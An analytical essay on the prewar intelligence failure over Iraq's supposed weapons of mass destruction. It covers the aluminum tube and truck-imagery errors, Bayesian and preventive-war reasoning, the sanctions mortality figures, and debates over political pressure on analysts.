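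The tubes Iraq was trying to buy were a much better match for the Nasser 81, a rocket that Iraqi engineers had copied from the Italian Medusa. In 1996 IAEA inspectors had found more than 66,000 tubes for this rocket at the Nasser rocket factory. Iraq declared that they were 7075-T6 aluminum, 900 millimeters long and 81 millimeters across, with walls 3.3 millimeters thick. The tubes it now wanted were made of the same material and were exactly the same size.

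### How the agencies divided

The Energy Department, which has most of the US government's nuclear expertise, noticed the match early and published the dimensions of the Nasser 81 tubes in August 2001. Its experts accepted that Iraq could make centrifuges from such tubes but thought Iraq was very unlikely to try. The tubes were about half as wide as the rotor in Iraq's best machine from before the Gulf War, and their walls were more than three times as thick as those of known aluminum rotors.

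The Energy Department's Oak Ridge laboratory calculated that Iraq's earlier prototype centrifuge, built with German help and a carbon-fiber rotor, could separate four to five times as much uranium as one made from the tubes. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of the tube-based centrifuges to produce one bomb a year. It was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 of them, and no country with a secret bomb program had ever run a plant of that size.

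The CIA replied that Iraq would build whatever centrifuge it could, even if better designs existed. The only centrifuges Iraq had built without extensive help from foreign experts had aluminum rotors. The argument was reasonable, because a country under sanctions might well settle for unsuitable tubes, but it did not explain why the tubes were exactly the size of Iraq's own rockets.

The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center had the government's leading experts on conventional weapons, and it made the most damaging mistake. It judged that the tubes were poor choices for rocket bodies because their walls were too thick and their specifications too exact. Its two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Nasser 81 and later said they had not received the Energy Department's reports. One analyst at the center learned of the department's position only from the CIA and the Defense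 Intelligence Agency, which strongly disagreed with that position.

The Army's rocket experts thought the tubes were wrong for rockets, and the Energy Department's nuclear experts thought they were wrong for centrifuges. The CIA accepted the Army's opinion, overruled the Energy Department's, and used the Army's to justify greater confidence in its own view that the tubes were for centrifuges. Rocket engineers at the Defense Department could have corrected the Army's mistake. When Senate committee staff later asked them about the claim that the alloy was unusually expensive for rockets, they said it was "not correct at all".

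The CIA also passed up chances to check. In early September 2002 one of its officers suggested getting the specifications of the Italian Medusa rocket to see whether they matched the tubes. The agency refused because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges. Later that month it hired contractors to assess the tubes. They received the CIA's data and analysis on September 16, spoke to no other agency, and delivered a paper the next day that supported the CIA's judgment.

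Physical tests did not settle the dispute over the tubes. A contractor spun one at 60,000 revolutions per minute, and the agencies described the result in the Estimate as a rough sign that the tube could serve as a rotor. In January 2003 further tests seemed to show that the tubes were too weak. The CIA objected that the test equipment might have failed rather than the tubes, and the contractors produced corrected data showing a tube could spin at 90,000 revolutions per minute. The Energy Department was not persuaded, and even a clear success would have shown only that the tubes could work in a centrifuge, which the department had never denied.

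The analysts met on September 25, 2002, to agree on the text of the Estimate. The agencies responsible for intercepted communications and satellite imagery supported the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. Nobody from the Army center attended, though the Estimate cited the center's opinion. Tenet, who was responsible for coordinating all the agencies, testified that he first learned of the dispute that month, about a year and a half after it began.

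The Energy Department then weakened its own dissent by saying that the tubes were probably for rockets but that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program anyway. It based the second judgment on reports about uranium from Niger, Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, construction at suspect sites and the movements of former nuclear scientists. All of this evidence was weak. Sources had indicated that the magnets were probably for missiles. The agencies also wrote that many workers at the new magnet plant had come from the old centrifuge program, but those workers had worked on a different method of enrichment.

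One Energy Department analyst told the commission that "DOE didn't want to come out before the war and say [Iraq] wasn't reconstituting", though he denied that anyone had put political pressure on the department. As a result, only the State Department's bureau rejected the overall conclusion, seeing at most a limited effort to rebuild.

### What the tubes were for

The ISG concluded after the war that Iraq's efforts to make 81 mm rockets best explained the tubes. It found no sign that anyone had tried to design a centrifuge with rotors of that size. Jafar, the former head of enrichment, told investigators that such a machine was possible but impractical. He also said rockets would have made a poor cover story, since Iraq had difficulty importing anything.

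Iraqi engineers also had ordinary reasons for the tubes' exact specifications. The rockets scattered too widely, and the head of Iraq's military industries wanted quick results. The engineers had no time to find the cause, so they demanded more precise tubes and hoped that would help. Some wanted to look as if they were doing something. Corroded tubes had caused misfires, which could explain why Iraq asked for a protective coating and careful shipping.

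Some of the evidence did not fit the rocket explanation well. Iraq had previously built rockets from less precise tubes, and just before the war it was accepting lower-quality tubes made in Iraq while still looking for better ones abroad. The Iraq Survey Group blamed most of this on inefficiency and fear of senior officials. Someone had also asked a supplier about tubes 84 millimeters wide, which would not fit the rocket, but the group found no clear sign that the request came from Iraq.

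The strongest evidence against the centrifuge theory was how Iraq used the aluminum shafts it already had. It had imported 500 tons of them before 1990, and at 120 millimeters wide they would have made better centrifuges than the narrower tubes in dispute. In the months before the invasion, Iraq was using these shafts in its rocket program, although a government desperate for centrifuge rotors would probably have saved them.

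The CIA's analysts eventually accepted that the tubes were most likely for rockets. As of March 2005, two years after the invasion, the agency had still not published a reassessment.

### More photographs of the same trucks

The agencies changed their minds about chemical weapons even faster. Through 2001 they had no evidence that Iraq had resumed large-scale production, and in early 2002 they estimated its stock at 10 to 100 metric tons. By October they believed that production had resumed and that Iraq probably had at least 100 tons and possibly 500. They changed their view mainly because of satellite photographs of trucks, though they also had some reports from human sources.

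From March 2002, analysts saw trucks moving material to and from ammunition depots. At about 11 sites, some features of the activity suggested chemical weapons. The most important was a distinctive tanker, known as the Samarra-type truck, which had accompanied chemical munitions in the late 1980s and during the Gulf War. Analysts took the tankers as a sign of chemical weapons. They inferred from the number of shipments that Iraq had already distributed these weapons to its forces, and therefore that it must have made more within the past year.

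Every step depended on the one before. An analyst who is 80 percent sure of each of three such steps, assuming the earlier ones are right, should be only about 51 percent sure of all three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The Senate committee used the term "layering" for building new judgments on earlier ones without carrying over their uncertainty. Readers of the Estimate could not see that its claim about new production depended largely on a tanker's activity at a depot.

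The apparent increase in activity was also doubtful. American satellites had mostly been used to watch Iraq's air defenses, but in 2001 and 2002 the US government more than doubled its coverage of suspected weapons sites. Coverage began to expand further in March 2002, when analysts started to notice more trucks. Many of the analysts did not know that coverage had increased.

If a tanker visits a depot on one day in five, five satellite photographs a month will show a tanker about once, and 20 will show one about four times, even though activity at the depot has not changed. To detect a real increase, analysts would have had to compare the share of photographs that showed tankers over time, but for some depots they had no earlier series. One was the Al Musayyib barracks, which was important to their case but had not been regularly photographed by satellite before March.

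The commission said that the increase "may have been due, at least in part" to the extra photographs, but did not estimate how large a part. The trucks were weak evidence even if they really had become more common. After the war, imagery analysts looked again at Al Musayyib and concluded that they had been watching ordinary maintenance and supply work. Tankers of this kind could also have carried water or been there in case of fire.

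The agencies reasoned similarly about drones. Iraq had admitted planning, before the Gulf War, to turn a MiG-21 jet into a pilotless aircraft that would spray biological agents. Analysts took a later project, based on the L-29 training jet, to be its successor. When an L-29 crashed in 2000, they inferred that Iraq's new small drones had replaced that project and so were probably for biological weapons too. Almost no direct reporting supported this, and the Air Force's intelligence director, whose experts knew the most about aircraft, thought the drones were mainly for reconnaissance.

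The agencies warned in the Estimate that the drones might threaten the United States, because an Iraqi buyer had tried to get mapping software that covered American territory. Iraqi officials later told the ISG that the software had come as part of a package with the autopilots they wanted. The CIA had already backed away from its interpretation by early March 2003.

### What the evidence should have done to the belief

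Bayes' rule describes how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a belief of 90 percent is the same as odds of 9 to 1:

*new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the belief is true, divided by how probable it is if the belief is false. A ratio above 1 should strengthen the belief, a ratio below 1 should weaken it, and a ratio of exactly 1 should leave it unchanged, however suspicious the evidence looks.

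Suppose that an analyst is 90 percent sure that Iraq has a hidden program, and that such a program would escape any one search 90 percent of the time. If there is no program, a search is certain to find nothing. The likelihood ratio of an empty search is therefore 0.9 divided by 1, and the odds fall from 9 to 8.1, which is a belief of 89 percent. One failed search hardly matters, and the analyst would be right to shrug it off. Many failed searches together matter much more, provided that they are independent:

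| Empty searches | Belief if a program escapes 90% of searches | Belief if concealment is perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 89% | 90% |
| 5 | 84% | 90% |
| 10 | 76% | 90% |
| 20 | 52% | 90% |

In the last column, the analyst assumes that Iraq can hide anything. An empty search is then equally likely whether or not there is a program, so the ratio is 1 and no number of empty searches can change the belief.

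Searches are rarely independent, because a trick that defeats one team of inspectors may well defeat the next. This makes the analysts' stubbornness easier to understand. Suppose an analyst is 90 percent sure that a hidden program exists, and thinks it is equally likely to be one that nobody can find or one that each search has a 20 percent chance of finding. A single search would miss such a program 90 percent of the time on average. Ten empty searches would lower the analyst's belief only to 83 percent, and no number of them could lower it below about 82 percent. Almost all of the remaining belief would be in a program that nobody can find.

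The CIA told policymakers that it had little information on Iraq's programs but suggested that this was partly because Iraq was so good at hiding them. The Senate committee noted that when the agencies admitted uncertainty in the Estimate, they sometimes implied that Iraq might have even more than they thought, without adding that it might have less.

A search that finds nothing can leave a belief in hidden weapons unchanged, but it should never strengthen it, because the search is certain to find nothing if there is nothing to find. Some analysts also let this kind of evidence strengthen their belief. Iraq said the tubes were for rockets. An honest government would have said this and a lying one might have too, so the explanation was at best neutral for the centrifuge theory. The Army center called it "a poorly disguised cover story" and took it as a sign that Iraq knew its secret had been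 discovered.

Most of the evidence about the tubes did little to show whether Iraq wanted them for centrifuges or rockets. If there was an 80 percent chance that Iraq would use a high-strength alloy for either purpose, an analyst who thought centrifuges were 50 percent likely should have thought the same after learning about the alloy. Iraq's use of front companies also did little to settle the question, since it bought many kinds of goods through them. More evidence like this makes a report longer and more alarming, but doesn't make its conclusion more likely.

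The tubes had exactly the same dimensions as those in Iraq's own rocket, which favored the rocket theory over the centrifuge theory. This match was almost certain if Iraq wanted copies of the rocket, but would have been a strange coincidence if it wanted centrifuges. If the chance of that coincidence was 1 in 20, an analyst who was 90 percent sure of the centrifuge theory should have lowered their confidence to about 31 percent.

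The analyst could reply that Iraq might have chosen those dimensions to disguise the order. If that raises the chance of a match to 1 in 4, the analyst's confidence falls only to 69 percent. This argument is legitimate, but Iraq would have had to accept much worse centrifuges for a disguise that did not stop other countries from seizing the shipment. An analyst who uses deception to explain awkward evidence should have some independent reason to expect that particular deception.

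Recognizing that the tubes were rocket parts would not have proved that Iraq had no nuclear program, since a country can build rockets and centrifuges at the same time. But it would have removed the main reason analysts changed their minds between December 2000 and October 2002.

### Groupthink, presumption or a reasonable mistake

The official investigations agreed on most of these facts but explained them differently. The Senate committee blamed groupthink, a term psychologist Irving Janis introduced in the 1970s for bad decisions by people who adjust their opinions to fit what they take to be the consensus. The senators found several of the usual signs, including little interest in alternatives and a habit of explaining away inconvenient evidence. The agencies had procedures for challenging shared assumptions, such as appointing a team to argue the other side, but nobody used them. The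 National Intelligence Council also skipped its usual review by outside experts because it was short of time, though its vice chairman said such a panel would only have been "an amen chorus".

Groupthink does not describe the whole case well. Analysts argued fiercely about the tubes for a year and a half, and the dissenters explained their views at length in the Estimate. The Air Force dissented about the drones. But almost nobody challenged the general idea that Iraq had active programs. The Energy Department, the clearest example, rejected the main evidence for a nuclear program but still believed the program existed. Analysts all knew that Iraq had used chemical weapons, lied about its programs and obstructed inspectors, and many of them would probably have reached the same view on their own.

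The Robb-Silberman Commission gave less attention to group psychology. Its *Case Study* said that analysts began with a reasonable hypothesis, that Iraq probably still had weapons and wanted more, which over time "hardened into a presumption". They came to accept weak evidence that Iraq had weapons and to require proof that it did not. This explanation fits the dispute over the aluminum tubes better than groupthink does, because it shows how analysts could disagree about the details and still ignore what the details implied, but it does not explain very well why the hypothesis hardened.

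Kerr and colleagues suggested a partial explanation. The agencies had moved much of the work on Iraq's weapons to technical specialists, who, they argued, tend to assemble scattered evidence into a coherent program and to treat a program as a capability. Experts on Iraqi politics and society, who might have asked whether a poor, frightened and badly run government would really behave that way, did not properly review the work. The agencies had also shifted from long studies to short papers for immediate use, which gave analysts fewer occasions to re-examine their assumptions.

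All the investigators rejected the popular explanation that the White House had pressured analysts into their conclusions. Analysts told the commission that pressure had never led them to change a judgment, and the senators found no evidence that it had. Politics was still relevant, as the remark about the Energy Department's reluctance before the war shows. But analysts had been making many of the same assumptions since the early 1990s, under a different president.

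The political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied the failure for the US government, was more forgiving. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), he accepted that analysts had made serious errors, including ignoring the significance of missing evidence, but argued that better work would have made their judgments less certain rather than fundamentally different. *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, a Wall Street Journal review of the book, quotes his view that the agencies' reading of Saddam was "very plausible, much more so than the alternatives". Good reasoning can lead to a wrong answer when the truth is unlikely, so the analysts' mistake does not by itself show that they reasoned badly.

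In *The mother of all post-mortems*, Jervis (2017) also doubted that investigators could judge the analysts fairly once they knew Iraq had no active programs. He observed that if Saddam had turned out to have such programs, few people would have cared that the agencies had been overconfident or had exaggerated the reliability of their sources. His warning about the investigations is fair, but it does not excuse the errors. Anyone could have checked in 2001 that the tubes matched Iraq's rockets, without knowing what the ISG would find.

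Jervis and the official investigators disagreed less than some public statements suggested. When the Senate report came out, committee chairman Pat Roberts called the prewar assessments "unreasonable and largely unsupported by the available intelligence", RFE/RL reported. But in the report, the committee said it had been reasonable to think that Iraq still had weapons. It objected that the agencies had presented their judgments as facts. The commission went further on chemical weapons, calling the belief that Iraq retained a capability "the only sensible conclusion", although it rejected the claim that production had resumed.

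Jervis's argument is weakest for the nuclear program. Without the tubes, the agencies would have had a few purchases of goods with other possible uses, some reassigned scientists and an unconfirmed story about uranium. On that evidence, they should have stayed close to their December 2000 judgment that Iraq wanted a bomb but had not taken major steps toward one. The Estimate reached a different conclusion, but the State Department's intelligence bureau came close to this one at the time.

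His argument works better for chemical weapons. If analysts had discounted the trucks, they would probably have gone back to their early 2002 estimate that Iraq had 10 to 100 tons, left over or made in small amounts. That estimate was also wrong, but it was much more cautious than the one they gave in October.

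## How the belief supported sanctions and then war

Governments acted on their belief in Iraq's weapons long before the 2002 Estimate. The belief supported more than twelve years of sanctions, the 1998 bombing and the 2003 invasion. It was rarely the only motive, and scholars still disagree about how much the invasion depended on it.

### Sanctions and their human cost

The Security Council imposed the embargo in August 1990 to get Iraq out of Kuwait. After the Gulf War, it made disarmament a condition for lifting the embargo, so doubt about Iraq's weapons became the official reason for continuing it. American leaders also saw sanctions as a way to deny Iraq the means to rebuild its weapons programs, as President Bill Clinton said in an October 1998 statement in the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1998). That argument applied even if Iraq had no weapons left, since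 Saddam could have spent oil money on new ones.

The sanctions mainly hurt ordinary Iraqis. Iraq had imported about 70 percent of its food and could pay for much less without oil exports, though the government quickly introduced rationing. Bombing had also damaged the water, sewage and electricity systems. In April 1995 the Security Council voted to let Iraq sell oil for food and medicine, but negotiations with Saddam's government were slow, and supplies did not improve greatly until about March 1998.

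The best-known claim about the sanctions is that they killed half a million children. It came mainly from a large 1999 survey by UNICEF and the Iraqi government, which suggested that the death rate among children under five in central and southern Iraq had more than doubled in ten years. UNICEF's director said that 500,000 fewer children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if child mortality had kept falling as it had in the 1980s.

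Dyson and Cetorelli (2017), in *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq*, compared that survey with three others from 2004, 2006 and 2011. All three put the child death rate in the late 1990s at about 40 per 1,000 births, compared with more than 130 in the 1999 survey, and none showed a large and lasting rise after 1990. Dyson and Cetorelli concluded that Saddam's government, which had supplied the interviewers in the center and south, had rigged the results to get sanctions lifted. People believed the 1999 figures partly because they already thought sanctions were doing terrible harm.

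Both sides of the debate over the invasion used the false figures. Opponents cited them to warn of what a war could do to Iraqi children. Tony Blair, who had taken Britain into the war as prime minister, cited them as proof of its benefits. He told an official inquiry in 2010 that child mortality had fallen from 130 per 1,000 to 40 after Saddam's removal. According to Dyson and Cetorelli, the rate was already about 40 before the invasion.

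Sanctions still did serious harm, even though the half-million figure is wrong. They made food and medicine scarcer and left Iraq less able to repair what the bombing had destroyed. *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality*, a study of many countries, finds that sanctions harm health on a scale similar to armed conflict. An average across countries cannot show how many people sanctions killed in Iraq, and nobody has a reliable number.

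### No-fly zones, air strikes and regime change

The no-fly zones began as a response to repression rather than to weapons. After the Gulf War, Saddam's forces attacked rebellious Kurds in the north and Shia in the south, and American, British and French aircraft began patrols to stop Iraqi planes from flying there. According to the UK Ministry of Defence (2009), the patrols protected these groups from all-out air attack and helped to monitor whether Saddam was obeying Resolution 688, the Security Council's demand that the repression end. But the zones became part of a wider policy of containment, which used military pressure and sanctions to keep Iraq weak.

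The United States and Britain bombed Iraq from December 16 to 19, 1998, in Operation Desert Fox. They cited Iraq's failure to cooperate with UNSCOM and their growing concern that it was still developing chemical and biological weapons. They did not ask the Security Council for specific authorization. The British government said afterward that the strikes had "set back" Iraq's ability to make such weapons again, according to *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, part of a later British inquiry's report.

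The Iraq Survey Group found that both programs had ended years before the 1998 bombing, although Iraq's missile work was real. Because there were no weapons left to destroy, none could turn up later to show that the bombing had failed. Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, wrote in her memoir that by July 2003 the 1998 strikes appeared to have been more successful than anyone had known. She could therefore explain why searchers were finding nothing without concluding that the weapons were already gone before the strikes.

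Two months before Desert Fox, the US Congress declared in the *Iraq Liberation Act of 1998* that the United States should support efforts to remove Saddam's government. The law allowed the president to give Iraqi opposition groups up to $97 million worth of military equipment and training, and $2 million for broadcasting. Its last section ruled out reading it as authorization for an invasion. The reasons listed in the law began with Iraq's attack on Iran in 1980 and included the killing of Kurds, the invasion of Kuwait, a plot to assassinate a former American president and the obstruction of inspectors. Proof that Iraq had disarmed would have addressed only some of these reasons.

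### What changed after September 11

Congressional Digest's *Recent Action Authorizing Military Force Against Iraq* (2002) notes that the Bush administration mostly continued Clinton's policy before the attacks of September 11, 2001. Britain also kept to this policy. The Iraq Inquiry (2016), led by the retired civil servant John Chilcot, found that in 1999 British ministers had called containment the "only viable way" to deal with Iraq. They thought a policy of toppling Saddam would have no useful international support.

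By early 2001 containment was under strain. Iraq had refused to admit UNMOVIC, even though the Security Council had offered to suspend sanctions before disarmament was complete if Iraq cooperated in key areas. Illicit income made it easier for Saddam to refuse. In February 2001 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which produces the government's agreed intelligence assessments, estimated that he could obtain $1.5 to $1.8 billion that year through smuggling and abuse of the oil-for-food program. Most countries wanted economic sanctions to end, but the British government still described containment as broadly successful.

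The September 11 attacks did not produce new evidence that Iraq had weapons or was helping terrorists. In November 2001 the Joint Intelligence Committee judged that Iraq had played no part in the attacks and that practical cooperation between Iraq and al-Qaeda was "unlikely". It saw no credible evidence that Iraq had secretly passed WMD technology to terrorists. It thought Iraq might use such weapons in terrorist attacks, but only if the government faced a serious and imminent threat of collapse, which an invasion would create.

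After September 11, leaders would accept less risk. Witnesses told the Iraq Inquiry that the "calculus of risk" had changed because governments felt they had to act before a danger became a threat. The attacks had shown that terrorists were willing to kill thousands of people at once, so leaders worried more about such people obtaining a biological or nuclear weapon. The quick defeat of the Taliban in Afghanistan that autumn probably also made another war look easier.

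The inquiry found that Bush decided at the end of 2001 to pursue regime change in Iraq. The Joint Intelligence Committee's assessment of al-Qaeda was only weeks old then, and the US agencies had not yet begun the 2002 Estimate. They had last jointly assessed Iraq's nuclear program in December 2000, when they had seen no major steps to rebuild it.

### Attacking on suspicion

A preventive war is one begun to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous later. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued that a strong state can have good reason to start such a war on suspicion alone. They considered a weak state that can invest in weapons and a strong state that would lose power if the weak state succeeded. If the strong state can see the investment, the threat of attack deters the weak state from making it, and there is no war. If the weak state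 might be able to arm in secret, it may be tempted to try. The strong state knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

Bush made a similar argument in an October 2002 speech, saying that the United States could not wait for final proof of a nuclear threat because that proof might come as a mushroom cloud.

A simple rule shows when suspicion is enough:

*attack if probability of a program × loss it threatens > cost of war*

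Suppose a rival's weapons program threatens a loss of 100. If the expected loss from war is 20, any probability above 20 percent that the program exists justifies an attack. If the expected loss from war is 80, the probability must be above 80 percent.

| Probability of a program | Expected loss if left alone | If war costs 20 | If war costs 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | Attack | Attack |
| 60% | 60 | Attack | Do not attack |
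| 30% | 30 | Attack | Do not attack |
| 10% | 10 | Do not attack | Do not attack |

If leaders expect an easy war, analysts could lower their estimate of the chance that Iraq has weapons from 90 to 30 percent without affecting the decision to invade. Jervis argues that better intelligence work on Iraq would mainly have made the agencies less certain. That might have prevented the war only if leaders had expected it to be difficult.

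The rule may also explain why officials talked so much about nuclear weapons and terrorists. Old mustard shells in an Iraqi depot could do the United States almost no harm, so even certainty that they existed would not have justified an invasion. A nuclear weapon in the hands of al-Qaeda could do enormous harm. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Cheney said in late 2001 that if there was a one percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the government should respond as if it were certain. Going to war over a one percent chance makes sense only if the harm it might prevent is at least a hundred times the harm done by the war.

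Debs and Monteiro's argument adds the weak state's choice to this calculation. Suppose war costs 20 and the strong state can't see whether the weak state is arming. If the weak state never armed, the strong state would never attack, so the weak state could arm safely. If it always armed, the strong state would always attack, and the weapons would be wasted. The only stable outcome is for both to be unpredictable. The weak state arms 20 percent of the time, so the strong state neither gains nor loses on average by attacking. The strong state attacks just often enough that the weak state neither gains nor loses on average by arming. Four out of five attacks then hit a country with no program.

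If war lowers the attacker's payoff by 80, the same reasoning implies that the weak state arms 80 percent of the time and only one attack in five is a mistake. A state that loses less by fighting deters more rivals from arming, so the rivals it attacks on suspicion are more likely to be unarmed. Game Theory 101's *The Iraq War*, a teaching page, calls such a mistaken attack an "accidental preventive war" that looks silly afterward but was rational at the time.

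Iraq partly fits this model because the United States was much stronger, expected a quick victory and could not see inside the country. But American leaders said they were nearly certain, and did not think they were gambling on a 20 percent chance. In the model, a well-informed government might make such a mistake through bad luck, whereas the CIA could have avoided some of its mistakes by checking its evidence.

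Uncertainty can also make war less likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* points out that states must estimate future changes in power from past and present capabilities. States that keep updating those estimates and allow for their own uncertainty fight less often than predicted by models that assume perfect foresight. The US agencies had not updated their view of Iraq in this way.

The simple rule leaves out several things that mattered in Iraq, including the option of waiting for inspections. Suppose a program is 50 percent likely, and the strong state would lose 100 by leaving a program alone, 20 by going to war and 2 by waiting for inspectors. If a program exists, inspectors would find it 90 percent of the time. There is then a 45 percent chance that they find a program and war follows. If they find nothing, the chance that they missed a program is only about 9 percent, so the strong state can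 leave its rival alone. The expected loss from waiting is 16 (9 from war, 5 from programs that inspectors miss and 2 from the delay), compared with 20 from attacking at once. If the loss from war is 40 instead, the expected loss is 25 from waiting and 40 from attacking at once, so waiting reduces the loss by 15 rather than 4.

Waiting for inspections helps the strong state only if the results might change its decision to attack. If inspectors would find an existing program only 20 percent of the time, a search that finds nothing lowers the chance that one exists from 50 percent to just 44 percent. The strong state would attack anyway, and the delay would have left it worse off. Cheney took roughly this view in August 2002 when he warned that new inspections would give false comfort. By contrast, the Iraq Inquiry concluded that in March 2003, when inspectors were at work and reporting better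 cooperation, the diplomatic options "had not at that stage been exhausted" and war was not a last resort.

The rule also depends on an honest estimate of the losses war will cause. A government that expects losses of 20 will attack at a probability of 60 percent, but if the losses turn out to be 80, the attack was a mistake even by the government's own standard. In Iraq the invaders prepared badly for the occupation, and years of violence followed. Most of the dead were Iraqis, whom a calculation of American losses would leave out.

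### Did the policy come first?

Many critics think the belief in Iraq's weapons was a justification for the war rather than its cause, because American leaders already wanted to remove Saddam. The dates partly support this view. Bush chose regime change months before the agencies produced the Estimate, and Congress, not the White House, asked for the Estimate. In February 2002 Richard Dearlove, the head of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service, told London that Washington was considering an ultimatum on inspectors that set the bar "so high that Saddam Hussein would be unable to comply".

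In *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (2004), the political scientist Chaim Kaufmann made an early case that the administration had exaggerated the danger. He offered tests for telling threat inflation from an honest mistake. By these tests, officials inflate a threat if they make claims that disinterested experts would not find plausible, assume the worst on many largely unrelated questions, demand less proof for alarming reports than for reassuring ones, or argue in a circle. He accused the administration of using Saddam's hostile intentions as evidence of his weapons and the weapons as evidence of his intentions.

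Kaufmann then asked why public debate in a democracy had not exposed the weak claims. He argued that the White House controlled the secret intelligence and could release whatever helped its case, that it had more authority on foreign policy than its critics, and that the press and the opposition party did little to challenge it after September 11.

His argument is strongest on the nuclear program and on Iraq's supposed links with al-Qaeda, where many specialists disagreed with the administration at the time. It is weaker on chemical and biological weapons. Most governments, including some that opposed the war, suspected that Iraq still had some, so claiming this was within the range of expert opinion. Officials exaggerated mostly by sounding too certain and by making these weapons seem too dangerous.

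Kaufmann explained how the administration sold the war, but not why it wanted one. Ahsan Butt, another political scientist, proposed a motive in *Why did the United States Invade Iraq in 2003?* (2019). He argued that the September 11 attacks had made the United States look vulnerable, and that its leaders wanted to restore its reputation by publicly crushing an enemy. In his account, the Taliban were too weak for their defeat to impress anyone, while Iraq was a well-known and defiant Arab state that the US military could still beat easily.

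This explains better than fear of weapons does why Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld raised the idea of striking Saddam within hours of the September 11 attacks, before anyone could have found new evidence against him. The choice to invade Iraq rather than North Korea fits both explanations. North Korea's nuclear program was more advanced than anything the agencies attributed to Iraq, but North Korea could have shelled Seoul in return, and a government worried about weapons might well attack before its enemy acquired that kind of deterrent.

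The historian Melvyn Leffler gave a more sympathetic account of Bush in *Confronting Saddam Hussein* (2023), based partly on interviews with senior officials. He argued that Bush made the important decisions himself and acted out of fear of another attack, confidence in American power and hubris about what it could achieve. In Leffler's view, Bush had not settled on war in 2001, and hoped the threat of force would either make Saddam disarm or bring him down, but never properly decided which he wanted.

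Leffler's account is compatible with the Iraq Inquiry's finding about the end of 2001, because a government can aim for regime change without having decided to invade. Its main weakness is that officials remembering an unpopular war had good reason to stress how frightened they had been. But there is other evidence that the fear was real. American troops advanced on Baghdad in chemical protection suits that slowed them down and made them miserable in the heat, and their commanders would hardly have ordered this for a threat they had invented.

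But sincere belief in the weapons does not prove that they were the motive. The simple rule can show the difference by including a benefit that war would bring whether or not Iraq had a program, such as a display of power or the removal of a hated dictator:

*attack if (probability of a program × loss) + other benefits of war > cost of war*

With a loss of 100, a cost of 80 and no other benefits, leaders would need to be more than 80 percent sure that Iraq had the weapons. If they valued the other benefits at 70, they would need to be only a little more than 10 percent sure. If they valued them at more than 80, they would attack even if they knew Iraq was disarmed. Fear makes the loss look larger and hubris makes the cost look smaller, so the rival explanations can all be partly right. They differ on how far Bush would have changed course if someone had convinced him that Iraq had no such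 weapons.

The belief was needed to win support for the war. British lawyers had consistently advised that regime change was not a legal basis for using force, so Blair's government made disarmament its stated aim. Without the claim that Iraq had the weapons, it would have had no case to put to Parliament. In the United States, Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz told an interviewer in May 2003 that officials had settled on weapons of mass destruction as the reason everyone could agree on. He named other concerns, including terrorism and Saddam's treatment of his own people, but he did not think that treatment would have justified risking American lives on such a scale.

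A different intelligence judgment might have made the war harder to start even if it had not changed Bush's mind. It would have mattered most in London and in Congress, where leaders had to persuade people who did not already want to remove Saddam.

### The dispute over political pressure

If the policy came first, officials might have pushed the agencies to support it. The investigators who rejected this explanation relied heavily on what analysts said about their own conduct. Neither the Robb-Silberman Commission nor the Senate committee's 2004 report examined how officials had used the intelligence.

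In June 2008 the Senate Intelligence Committee, by then under Democratic leadership, published a report comparing Bush administration officials' speeches with the intelligence they had. It found that their statements about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons generally matched what the agencies had told them, but that officials had not mentioned the agencies' deep disagreements about the nuclear program. The committee also found that the intelligence did not support officials' suggestions that Iraq and al-Qaeda were partners, and that it contradicted statements by Bush and Cheney that Saddam was prepared to give weapons to terrorists for attacks on the United States. Most of the committee's Republicans rejected the report as partisan.

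The Bush administration did not invent the belief in the weapons, but it exaggerated Iraq's connection with terrorism. Much of the argument for war depended on that connection, because it made a regional danger look like a threat to American cities.

The political scientist Joshua Rovner thinks the investigators looked for the wrong kind of pressure. In an essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, he distinguished direct politicization, in which officials bully analysts, from indirect politicization, in which officials signal what they would like to hear. They can do this by asking the same question repeatedly. Vincent Cannistraro, a former CIA official whom Rovner quotes, said that analysts who keep hearing "What about this?" start to concentrate on what their political masters want.

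Rovner argues that until mid-2002 analysts in Washington and London were candid about how little they knew. That summer their governments began to need public support for a confrontation with Iraq, and the assessments became more alarming and lost most of their caveats. He gives the example of the agencies' new upper limit of 500 tons of chemical agent, which they based on the size of Iraq's stockpile before the Gulf War rather than on new information.

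His best evidence comes from Britain, where Blair's government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons in September 2002. Daniel Pruce, who worked in the prime minister's communications office, suggested issuing it in the name of the Joint Intelligence Committee to make it more interesting to the media. He also wanted to emphasize the secret sources, writing that the more the government advertised that its "unsupported assertions" came from intelligence, the better. Blair then told Parliament that the intelligence was "extensive, detailed and authoritative".

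The Iraq Inquiry criticized the dossier but did not accuse Blair of lying. Blair wrote in his foreword that he believed the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. The inquiry accepted that he believed this but found that the intelligence had not established it, according to an extract published by IBTimes UK in *Chilcot report*. Blair also called Iraq a "current and serious threat to the UK national interest". The committee, however, had judged that Iraq's aims were limited to the regional balance of power and challenges at home, according to The Conversation's *Chilcot scolds Britain's intelligence community for its role in the Iraq war*. Chilcot found no evidence that Blair's office had improperly influenced the dossier's text, but thought the intelligence chiefs should have made the limits of the intelligence clear to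 Blair.

The most quoted evidence of politicization in Washington also comes from a British source, the minutes of a July 2002 meeting between Blair and his advisers. Dearlove, who had just returned from talks in Washington, told them that war now seemed inevitable and, according to the minutes, that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy". A newspaper published the minutes in 2005. They record an allied official's impression of the American debate, as written down by someone else, and do not identify any judgment that analysts changed.

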